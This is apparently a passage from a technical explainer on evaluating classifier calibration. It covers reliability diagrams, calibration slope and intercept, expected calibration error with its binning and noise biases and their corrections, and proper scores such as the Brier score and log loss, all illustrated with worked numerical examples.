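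The CORP curve also converges to the true one as the number of cases grows, while a diagram with a fixed number of bins generally does not. Equal-mass bins can match its rate of convergence if their number grows with the cube root of the number of cases. In simulations, however, CORP had smaller errors at every sample size than all the binning schemes that Dimitriadis and colleagues tried, except when the true curve was nearly flat. In that case, a very small number of bins did slightly better.

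If accuracy really does fall as confidence rises, PAV hides the dip. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that practitioners routinely dismiss such dips as artifacts, which is usually fair. Suppose, though, that a classifier is right 90% of the time at confidence 0.90 and only 70% of the time at 0.99, with equal numbers of cases. PAV pools the two groups and plots 80% for both, so the classifier looks overconfident at 0.90, where it is in fact calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that isotonic fits are suboptimal when the true curve is not monotonic. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that a long flat stretch is the warning sign. A plot of the raw frequencies can show whether the flat stretch hides a dip.

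CORP diagrams come with one of two kinds of band. Consistency bands lie around the diagonal and, like Bröcker and Smith's bars, show where the curve of a calibrated classifier would probably fall. Confidence bands lie around the fitted curve and show where the true curve probably is. A user who wants to know how often labels with confidence 0.9 are right needs the confidence bands.

### Calibration curves in medicine

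Medical statisticians usually plot the share of patients who have an outcome, such as cancer, against the predicted risk. A point below the diagonal means that the model overestimates risk. Overestimating risk differs from overconfidence, because a model that predicts a 2% risk for patients whose real risk is 10% is overconfident that they don't have cancer, but its point lies above the diagonal.

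Many of them draw a smooth curve instead of bins, using a method called loess. It estimates the event rate at each level of predicted risk from patients with similar predictions, giving the most similar patients the most weight. In *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, Austin and Steyerberg (2013) tested these curves on models with known faults and concluded that they are adequate for judging calibration, and clearer in larger samples. The overview *Calibration* repeats a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

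Van Calster and colleagues give an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The curve ran above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the model underestimated the risk at nearly every level. The number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of the predicted probabilities.

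Two numbers often accompany the curve, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. They go back to a paper by the statistician David Cox in 1958. Write the log-odds of a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). The method then fits the line

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The slope b measures whether the predictions are spread too widely. For example, suppose a = 0 and b = 0.5. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, so a predicted risk of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to a real risk of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A predicted 0.1 corresponds to a real 0.25, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

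This is the typical result of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four models for COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37.

The intercept measures whether the predictions are too low or too high overall. Van Calster and colleagues compute it with the slope fixed at 1, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its predictions were too low but had about the right spread. *Calibration* also describes a model for coronary artery disease that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its predictions were too high overall and too spread out.

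We can do the same for the running example by treating "the label is right" as the event. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is −0.34, because the confidence is too high on average. With the slope left free, the slope is 0.57 and the intercept is +0.11. This second line gives accuracies of 0.56, 0.61, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.86, all within 0.03 of the real ones. Readers could mistake its positive intercept for underconfidence, but the intercept only describes the line at a confidence of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero.

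Two numbers cannot replace the curve. A model that doubles every patient's odds has a slope of exactly 1 and is wrong about everybody. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers that used the slope nevertheless interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Adding the intercept catches this error but not every other. calzone's *COX calibration analysis*, the documentation of a software package, points out that errors in opposite directions at different levels of risk can leave a at 0 and b at 1. (The same page gets the sign of the intercept backwards.)

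### Errors that leave the points on the diagonal

Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions with confidence 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.88, of which 78 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the point lies on the diagonal. A user with a threshold of 0.85 would accept the worse group and review the better one. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, given enough cases. A CORP diagram would not, because PAV pools groups when accuracy falls as confidence rises.

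Finally, a diagram of confidence values covers only the predicted label. The classifier that produced the same output for all 100 chest patients has a top-label diagram with a single point at (0.4, 0.4), on the diagonal. Kängsepp and colleagues note that the same construction works for any yes-or-no event, so we can draw a separate diagram for each class. The point for pneumonia is at (0.3, 0.5) and the point for tuberculosis is at (0.3, 0.1), both far from the diagonal. This takes three diagrams for three diseases but 1,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes, and most of those will have very few cases except near zero.

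## Expected calibration error: calculation, variants and faults

A reliability diagram shows a separate gap between confidence and accuracy for every bin, which is too much detail for comparing thirty classifiers. Most researchers reduce it to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average of these gaps. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, trace the name to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. They prefer to read the E as "estimated", because published figures are estimates from a finite sample.

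### From gaps to one number

Over the whole population of cases, the definition is

ECE = average of | P(label correct | confidence) − confidence |

The average runs over all predictions, so common confidence values count for more than rare ones. If every case in a test set has a different confidence value, nobody can compute this directly, because the accuracy at each value is then 0 or 1. The standard estimate puts the cases into bins first:

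ECE ≈ sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

The most common setting is 15 bins of equal width. The running example has only five confidence values, so each can have its own bin.

| Confidence value | Accuracy | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
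| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.0050 |

Each bin holds a fifth of the cases, so the ECE is the average of the gaps, 0.06. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.10. It depends on a single bin, often one with very few cases in real data. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the mean squared gap, 0.005, or about 0.071. It gives large gaps more weight and is never smaller than the ECE.

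The name ECE is used for more than one of these. Roelofs and colleagues use the root-mean-square version, because very poor confidence values tend to do more harm. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) also squares the gaps but leaves out the square root. The ECE of the running example is 0.06 with absolute gaps, 0.071 with the root mean square and 0.005 with the mean square.

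### Versions for all classes and for equal bins

The chest classifier that gives every patient the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a top-label ECE of 0, although it is badly wrong about pneumonia and tuberculosis. A class-wise version computes the binned error for each class and averages the results. The gaps for the three classes are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the class-wise error is 0.13. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) introduced this as the static calibration error (SCE). *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) defines a root-mean-square version with a weight for each class, so a hospital could make tuberculosis count for more.

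Class-wise errors are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. For each case, the stated probabilities sum to 1 across the classes, and so do the true frequencies, so the gaps summed over all classes cannot exceed 2. With 1,000 classes, the average is therefore at most 0.002, however poor the classifier is.

The calibration error reported for a classifier depends on the code used to compute it as well as the named metric. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation of SCE pools the probabilities of all classes into one set of bins instead of treating each class separately. For the chest patients, this puts the pneumonia and tuberculosis probabilities in the same bin. That bin holds 200 stated probabilities of 0.3, of which 60 belong to the true disease, so the gap is 0. The pooled error is therefore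 0, although the classifier's class-wise error is 0.13.

Nixon and colleagues also proposed an adaptive calibration error (ACE), which is class-wise like SCE but uses equal-mass bins. Because all bins then have equal weight, ACE is a simple average of the gaps. Equal-mass bins can also be used for top-label ECE. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes the experiments of Nixon and colleagues as showing that measures with equal-mass bins depend less on the number of bins, and that measures covering all classes assess calibration better than top-label ones. Both SCE and ACE are still in use, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

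### Error that cancels inside a bin

A binned estimate is also too low when opposite errors cancel inside a bin. In the earlier example with confidence values of 0.82 and 0.88, the bin's point lies on the diagonal, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though both values are wrong by 0.10.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough data to ignore chance, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. The binned estimate averages the errors within each bin before taking the absolute value, while the true ECE takes absolute values before averaging. Positive and negative errors in the same bin can therefore cancel in the binned estimate but not in the true ECE. For any fixed set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49, in which the model's confidence is too high for half of each bin and too low for the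 other half.

This does not affect the ECE of the running example, because all its gaps have the same sign. Even with a single bin, its ECE is 0.75 − 0.69 = 0.06. But the root-mean-square error falls from 0.071 to 0.06, because a single bin averages the large and small gaps together.

To see how much error binning hides, Kumar and colleagues tested VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate it by Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with few parameters. They used another 5,000 to set the boundaries of equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the root-mean-square calibration error of the top-label confidence. With 15 bins, the error was about 0.02. The measured error rose significantly with more bins, and they conclude that the true error is at least twice as high. They found a similar result on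 CIFAR-10.

Published calibration errors for recalibrated networks were therefore probably too low, but nobody knows by how much, since even narrower bins might reveal more error.

### Error that comes from chance

More bins are not always better, however, because chance inflates the estimate. In a finite sample, some gaps between confidence and accuracy arise by chance, and they count as positive whichever way they go, so they never cancel between bins.

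If a perfectly calibrated classifier made the same 1,000 predictions as the one in the running example, its accuracy in each group would still differ from its confidence by chance. In a group of 200, the average difference is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the confidence value.

| Confidence value | Average gap by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.028 |
| 0.65 | 0.027 |
| 0.75 | 0.024 |
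| 0.85 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.022 |

So this classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.02, although its true ECE is 0. With 20 cases in each group instead of 200, its measured ECE would be about 0.07, higher than the overconfident classifier's 0.06.

Narrower bins hold fewer cases, which makes this problem worse. If ECE rises as the bins get narrower, the cause may be hidden error, noise or both. In the ImageNet test, hidden error is the more likely explanation unless there were very many bins. With 25,000 test images, noise from each extra bin adds at most 0.00001 to the squared error on average, while the step from 0.02 to 0.04 increases it by 0.0012.

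*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) shows how to balance the error from binning against the error from chance for a classifier with two classes. It assumes that the true frequency of the outcome changes only gradually with the stated probability. With B equal-width bins and n cases, the error from binning is then at most proportional to 1/B, and the error from chance is at most proportional to √(B/n). The sum of these limits is smallest when B grows with the cube root of n, so a thousand times as much data calls for ten times as many bins. That minimum shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The paper also notes that a binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true ECE, because the two errors have opposite signs.

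Roelofs and colleagues measured the net effect by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten networks trained on three image collections to create realistic artificial classifiers whose true calibration error was known. They then drew many artificial test sets and compared the estimated errors with the true ones. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, most clearly where the networks gave nearly all cases a very high confidence, as on CIFAR-10. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, which is a problem because people checking whether recalibration has worked most need an accurate estimate.

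Small test sets can reliably reveal only large calibration errors. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues measured how large an error had to be for them to detect it with a 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

### Subtracting the noise

Since the average effect of chance is predictable, we can subtract it. This is easiest with squared gaps. If a group has m cases and accuracy a, chance inflates its squared gap by about a(1 − a)/(m − 1). The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took over from meteorologists, subtracts this amount from every group:

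debiased squared error = sum over groups of (share of cases) × [ gap² − a(1 − a)/(m − 1) ]

In the running example, the subtraction lowers the squared gap for the group at 0.85 from 0.0100 to 0.0091. It lowers the average over all five groups from 0.0050 to 0.0040, and so the root-mean-square error from 0.071 to 0.063. With the same accuracies but only 20 cases per group, the average amount to subtract would be 0.0107, which is more than 0.0050. The result would be negative, so a hundred cases in total are too few to measure an error of this size.

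Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction greatly reduces the data needed when there are many bins. Without it, every bin adds a positive bias of roughly 1/n to the squared error, up to a constant, where n is the number of cases. The bin's size doesn't matter, because a smaller bin has a noisier accuracy but also a smaller weight, and the two effects offset each other. With B bins, the total bias is about B/n, so n has to grow in proportion to B to keep it down. The correction leaves random errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only as √B/n. Going from one bin to 100 therefore multiplies the data needed by about 10 instead of 100, if we ignore a logarithmic factor.

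They checked this on a recalibrated CIFAR-10 network. They treated the error measured on 7,000 images as the true value and estimated it from smaller samples. The debiased estimates were much closer to that value, especially with small samples or with 100 bins per class instead of 10.

The correction does not address errors that cancel inside a bin. It fully solves the problem only for a classifier that outputs a limited number of distinct values, which is one reason Kumar and colleagues propose a recalibration method whose outputs are limited in this way.

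Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their "sweep" method starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. In their simulations it had less bias than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, but more for perfectly calibrated ones. Both were better than the standard ECE, so using either one instead of the standard ECE matters more than which one is used.

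### The measure can decide which method wins

These faults matter mainly because they can affect classifiers unequally and so change their ranking. Kumar and colleagues cite results from Nixon and colleagues, among others, on two recalibration methods. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, while vector scaling adjusts each class separately. Temperature scaling had the better top-label calibration, but vector scaling was better by the class-wise measures. Both kinds of measure are valid but assess different things, and a user who cares only about the predicted label should prefer temperature scaling here.

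Estimation errors can change which method ranks first even when the measures estimate the same quantity. Roelofs and colleagues took ten trained networks and, for each, asked which of three recalibration methods gave the smallest error. Choosing by standard ECE gave the right method for three networks, about what choosing at random would achieve. Choosing by the sweep gave it for seven. The sample is small, and the "right" answers were themselves estimates, taken from fitted curves on which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The sweep makes the same assumption, so the comparison may favour it. Even so, rankings based on standard ECE are hard to defend when it did no better than chance in this test.

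### A tiny change that makes a huge difference

The faults so far concern the estimate, but even the true ECE can change greatly when predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu show this with two equally likely cases, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1. A predictor that gives both cases a 0.5 probability of label 1 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the first probability falls to 0.499 and the second rises to 0.501, each value belongs to a single case with a certain outcome. The gap between probability and outcome is then 0.499 for both cases, so the ECE is also 0.499.

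Binned ECE can depend on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. With an odd number, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates the predictions and the binned ECE is almost 0.5.

Gopalan and Hu see this as a symptom of a larger problem, which is that a developer who finds a large ECE can't tell whether the model is badly miscalibrated or whether a change too small to notice would make it perfectly calibrated. One argument for the ECE here is that the second predictor separates the two cases perfectly, and a user who reads 0.501 as a coin toss loses that information. But a measure that changes from 0 to 0.499 when a computer stops rounding to two decimals is hard to use for monitoring a model. Smooth calibration error, a newer measure, doesn't have this jump and is low for both predictors.

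### What can be estimated, and under which assumptions

A similar example shows that data alone cannot determine the true ECE. Suppose all the confidence values are very close to 0.8, no two are equal, and 80% of the labels are right. Every label could have had an 80% chance of being right, in which case the ECE is about 0. It could also be that labels at some confidence values are always right and those at the values in between are always wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then about 0.2 for 80% of the cases and 0.8 for the rest, so the ECE is about 0.32. If right and wrong labels alternate on a fine enough scale, no finite sample can distinguish the two possibilities.

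Chatterjee and Barber state that, for the squared error, if a predictor can output every value in some interval around 0.5, then every estimation method has some population on which its average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125, however large the sample. Every useful estimate therefore assumes something about the calibration curve, which gives the true accuracy at each confidence value.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the ECE that hold with a chosen probability for any sample size. One version assumes a limit on the calibration curve's total rise and fall. This is often reasonable, because the total is at most 1 if accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The method fits a step-shaped curve to one part of the data, measures the average distance between the curve and the confidence on another part, and adds allowances for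 error in the fit and in the measured average.

The other version needs no assumption about the original classifier, because it changes the classifier by adding a small random amount (on a scale of about 0.016) to every output. Each output value then mixes cases from nearby original values, which makes the calibration curve smooth. On three tasks (film reviews, spam and photographs), this barely reduced discrimination. The guarantee covers the altered classifier, so people would have to use that one.

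Both versions need a lot of data. Even the second, which gives the tighter limits, needs about ten million labelled cases to come within 0.01 or 0.02 of the true ECE. That is feasible for a music streaming service like Spotify, where Ciosek and colleagues work, but hardly for a hospital. Ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of their four artificial calibration curves. On the fourth, which oscillates wildly, it failed completely, and more data did not help. Someone with an ordinary test set cannot tell which kind of curve their classifier has, although it would be odd for a trained classifier to have one like the fourth.

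Chatterjee and Barber do away with bins. They sort the cases by stated probability, multiply each case's error by the error of its neighbour, and average the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × sum over neighbouring pairs of (outcome − probability) × (next outcome − next probability)

Two neighbours have almost the same stated probability, but chance affects their outcomes independently. The chance errors therefore cancel in the average product, leaving the squared gap that the neighbours share. On average, the result is never above the true squared error and is at most (V + 1)/n below it, where V is the total rise and fall of the gap as the stated probability increases. So this method also works only if the curve doesn't oscillate too much, but it works with far more oscillation than a few wide bins do.

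They tested it on four ready-made models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. For all four models, it came closer to the reference value than plain binned estimates did. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two, so no single choice of bins was safe. The test doesn't show that ranking beats debiasing, because the binned estimates in the comparison had no correction for noise and the reference value was itself a debiased binned estimate, from 50,000 reviews.

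Ranking also has a drawback, because comparing each case only with its neighbours wastes evidence when confidence is consistently too high or consistently too low. If we separate the tied values in the running example slightly, the average product is about 0.005. With 1,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier would score above 0.0095 about one time in 20. A test based on rankECE would therefore usually miss this overconfidence, even though the total number of correct labels shows it clearly.

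### Putting an interval around the number

Researchers often get error bars for the ECE from the bootstrap, which recomputes the ECE on many random resamples of the test set. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that these intervals contain the true ECE too rarely when it is small. One reason is that the estimate's random error shrinks much faster with more data for a calibrated classifier, whose true ECE is zero, than for a miscalibrated one. Another is that the ECE can't be negative.

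They derive an interval for the root-mean-square error that allows for both facts. It is valid for large samples if the calibration curve is smooth, the predictions cover the whole range and the number of bins grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. In simulations with only 100 cases, the interval contained the true value about as often as it should.

The new interval changed the conclusion about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data. The estimated error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.27%, so it is compatible with perfect calibration and also with an error larger than the one in the running example. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it suggests that the model is calibrated.

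Intervals also show whether the data can distinguish two methods. For a DenseNet-40 network classifying photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling gave a calibration error of 5.20%, with a 90% interval from 4.26% to 5.99%. Two methods that change the training instead gave 5.58% (4.63% to 6.38%) and 7.66% (6.80% to 8.43%). The second of these is clearly worse than temperature scaling, but the data do not show whether the first is.

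### What a reported ECE should state

An ECE of 0.03 reported alone could come from a well-calibrated classifier, a poorly calibrated one measured with wide bins, or a perfectly calibrated one measured on a small test set. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the kind of calibration (top-label, class-wise or for one particular class) and whether absolute or squared gaps were averaged. A paper that gives an ECE should also state the number and type of bins, any correction for noise, the number of test cases and an uncertainty interval for the estimate.

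*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* is a recent medical study that gets much of this right. It gives the formula for the error in the predicted probability of cancer and specifies 15 equal-mass bins. Because the ECE depends on the bins, the study also reports the calibration slope and intercept, which do not depend on them. It computes the error separately for each held-out part of the data before averaging, since overestimates in one part could otherwise cancel underestimates in another.

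For the running example, a full statement would be that the root-mean-square error for top-label calibration, estimated from 1,000 cases in five groups of 200, is 0.063 after correction for noise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.09 by the method of Sun and colleagues.

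## Proper scores: measuring calibration and informativeness together

The classifier with the lowest ECE may be useless. For example, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't help distinguish wet days from dry ones. Proper scores avoid this problem because they penalize both miscalibrated probabilities and probabilities that fail to separate the cases. They also don't require bins.

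### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two common ones are

Brier score = (p − y)²

log loss = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A classifier's score is its average penalty over all cases, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 (Brier) or 0.105 (log loss) if the event happens, and 0.81 or 2.30 if it doesn't. The Brier score of a forecast never exceeds 1, while the log loss is infinite if something happens that had a stated probability of 0. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors of all classes, which doubles the figure when there are two.)

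A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra, which Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, spells out for medical readers. If the true probability is q, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

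The forecast has no effect on the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% therefore does best to say 70%.

Some natural-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute error and the chance of rain were 70%, a forecast of 70% would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. The share of wrong labels is proper but not strictly proper, because a confidence of 0.51 in a label gives the same score as a confidence of 0.99.

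### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the cases by their stated probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in a group and its stated probability.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in a group and the overall frequency.
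- Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus the overall frequency.

In the running example the event is "the label is right", and its overall frequency is 0.69.

| Confidence value | Accuracy | Squared gap from confidence | Squared gap from 0.69 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.2475 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.0081 | 0.2425 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.2125 |
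| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.1975 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0100 | 0.0256 | 0.1375 |
| Average | | 0.0050 | 0.0114 | 0.2075 |

The uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, and 0.0050 − 0.0114 + 0.2139 = 0.2075, as it should be.

The reliability term has a misleading name, since a higher value means worse calibration. It is the mean square of the gaps used to calculate ECE. Resolution improves the score when forecasts sort cases into groups with different outcome frequencies, and it is zero if every forecast is the same. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency, so it describes the task and not the classifier. The classifier in the example beats that constant forecast by only 0.0064, because its overconfidence cancels almost half of the improvement from resolution.

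An older decomposition, from 1963, splits the score into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the same as the reliability term, and refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.2025 in the example. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that calibration error is exactly the loss that the best possible relabelling of the outputs would remove, and that refinement error is the loss that would remain. In the example, the best relabelling replaces 0.95 with 0.85, 0.85 with 0.75 and so on, which lowers the score from 0.2075 to 0.2025.

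In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) derives the same split for every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. For log loss, the running example has a calibration error of 0.0232 and a refinement error of 0.5914, which add up to its total loss of 0.6146.

How the Brier score splits into its terms depends on which event we score, even when the total is the same. The earlier spam filter gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to messages of which 90% and 30%, respectively, are actually spam. Its Brier score is 0.16 whether we score its confidence or its probability of spam, but the reliability term is 0 for the confidence and 0.01 for the probability of spam.

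### A lower score does not mean better calibration

Lane describes the Brier score as a calibration metric whose lower values mean that a model is well calibrated. Hoessly lists this belief among five common misconceptions, and two classifiers are enough to refute it. The first is the one in the running example. The second is also right 690 times in 1,000, but it uses only two confidence values:

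| Confidence value | Predictions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 500 | 320 |
| 0.74 | 500 | 370 |

The second classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is only 0.0025, so its Brier score is 0.2139 − 0.0025 = 0.2114, worse than the overconfident classifier's 0.2075.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) is more cautious and allows the Brier score only for relative assessment of calibration. Even that use is unsound for two classifiers like these, but it is valid for comparing a classifier with a recalibrated version of itself. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, point out that no function of a classifier's outputs can reduce its refinement error, so if the expected score falls after recalibration, the calibration error must have fallen. They base a large benchmark on this comparison.

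Comparisons between datasets are even worse, because the uncertainty term changes. Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were known. A model of osteoporosis, which about 7% of the patients had, got a Brier score of 0.064 with 0.1 added to every risk. A model of smoking, in which about 26% of the patients smoked, got a worse score of 0.168 even though every risk was exactly right.

### An average over decision thresholds

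Which of the two classifiers is more useful depends on the user. Suppose again that a wrong label costs 10 and that users trust the confidence values. If a review costs 3, the overconfident classifier has the lower total cost, at 2,600 compared with 2,800 for the calibrated one. If a review costs 1, the calibrated classifier has the lower total, at 1,000 compared with 1,100. The Brier score gives a single ranking by averaging over users.

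To see how, imagine one user for every decision threshold c between 0 and 1. Each acts if the stated probability is above c, loses c by acting needlessly and loses 1 − c by failing to act when the event happens. Suppose the forecast is p and the event happens. Then the users with thresholds above p have failed to act, and the average loss over all users is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below p have acted needlessly, and the average loss is p²/2. In both cases the average loss is half the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) includes the factor of one half. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit it, which doesn't change rankings.

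Log loss comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each threshold. The first integral becomes ∫ₚ¹ dc/c, which is −ln(p). The weight rises from 4 at a threshold of 0.5 to about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99. Thresholds between 0.91 and 0.99 together count for about as much as those between 0.5 and 0.91. In the running example, the groups at 0.85 and 0.95 are both overconfident by 0.10. They add equally to the calibration error in the Brier score, but the group at 0.95 adds about twice as much as the group at 0.85 to the calibration error in log loss.

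According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), every sufficiently regular proper score for two outcomes is a weighted sum of threshold losses, and every such sum is a proper score. Different weights give different scores. For example, putting all the weight on a threshold of 0.5 gives the share of wrong labels.

The weights explain an old disagreement about the Brier score. *The problem with the Brier score* considers an event with a true probability of 0.1 and two forecasts, 0 and 0.25. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecast of 0 scores better even though it calls the event impossible, and the paper concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted. Log loss ranks 0.25 higher, because the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty. But the forecast of 0 misleads only users with thresholds below 0.1, while the forecast of 0.25 misleads those with thresholds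 between 0.1 and 0.25, who are more numerous if all thresholds are equally common. The Brier score is therefore appropriate when users' thresholds are evenly spread, but not for rare disasters, where most users have very low thresholds.

The economist Reinhard Selten, in a passage that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes, criticized log loss for treating a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". In a comparison of solar flare forecasts, the Korean space weather agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log loss was infinite, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Dublin's was 0.587.

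Medical statisticians object that both scores include thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues agree and average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. This seems the best choice for anyone who knows the range. However, the resulting score is no longer strictly proper, so it does not penalize errors that don't move a forecast across any threshold in the range.

### Why training on a proper score may not give calibration

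Most neural networks learn by minimising log loss, and the true probabilities have the lowest expected log loss. But minimising log loss does not always produce a calibrated classifier, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They quote the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, as saying that logistic regression is calibrated because it minimises log loss.

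Their counterexample has one input, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below x = −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to about 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. Predicting 0.5 for every input would have been perfectly calibrated, but the log loss would have been higher. With a limited family of models, minimising the loss can mean accepting some calibration error in exchange for better refinement.

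Large neural networks are flexible enough to avoid this problem, but they can overfit. Once a network labels all its training cases correctly, it can always lower its training loss further by raising its confidence towards 1. That confidence is too high if the network is right on only 95% of new cases. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, on held-out photographs as a network trained, and found that they reached their minimums at different times. Stopping when the total loss is lowest therefore minimises neither. They recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrating. In their image experiments, this gave a lower final log loss than the usual procedure.

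To work out when a low loss implies calibration, Błasiok and colleagues start from the fact that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. If the predictor is calibrated, each output is already the best single forecast for the cases that receive it. If it isn't, replacing each output with the observed frequency among those cases lowers the loss. A calibrated predictor may still be far from the true probabilities for individual cases.

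No network could be expected to satisfy this for every conceivable adjustment, so they allow only smooth ones, in which the amount added to an output changes no faster than the output itself. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can lower the expected squared loss. They prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

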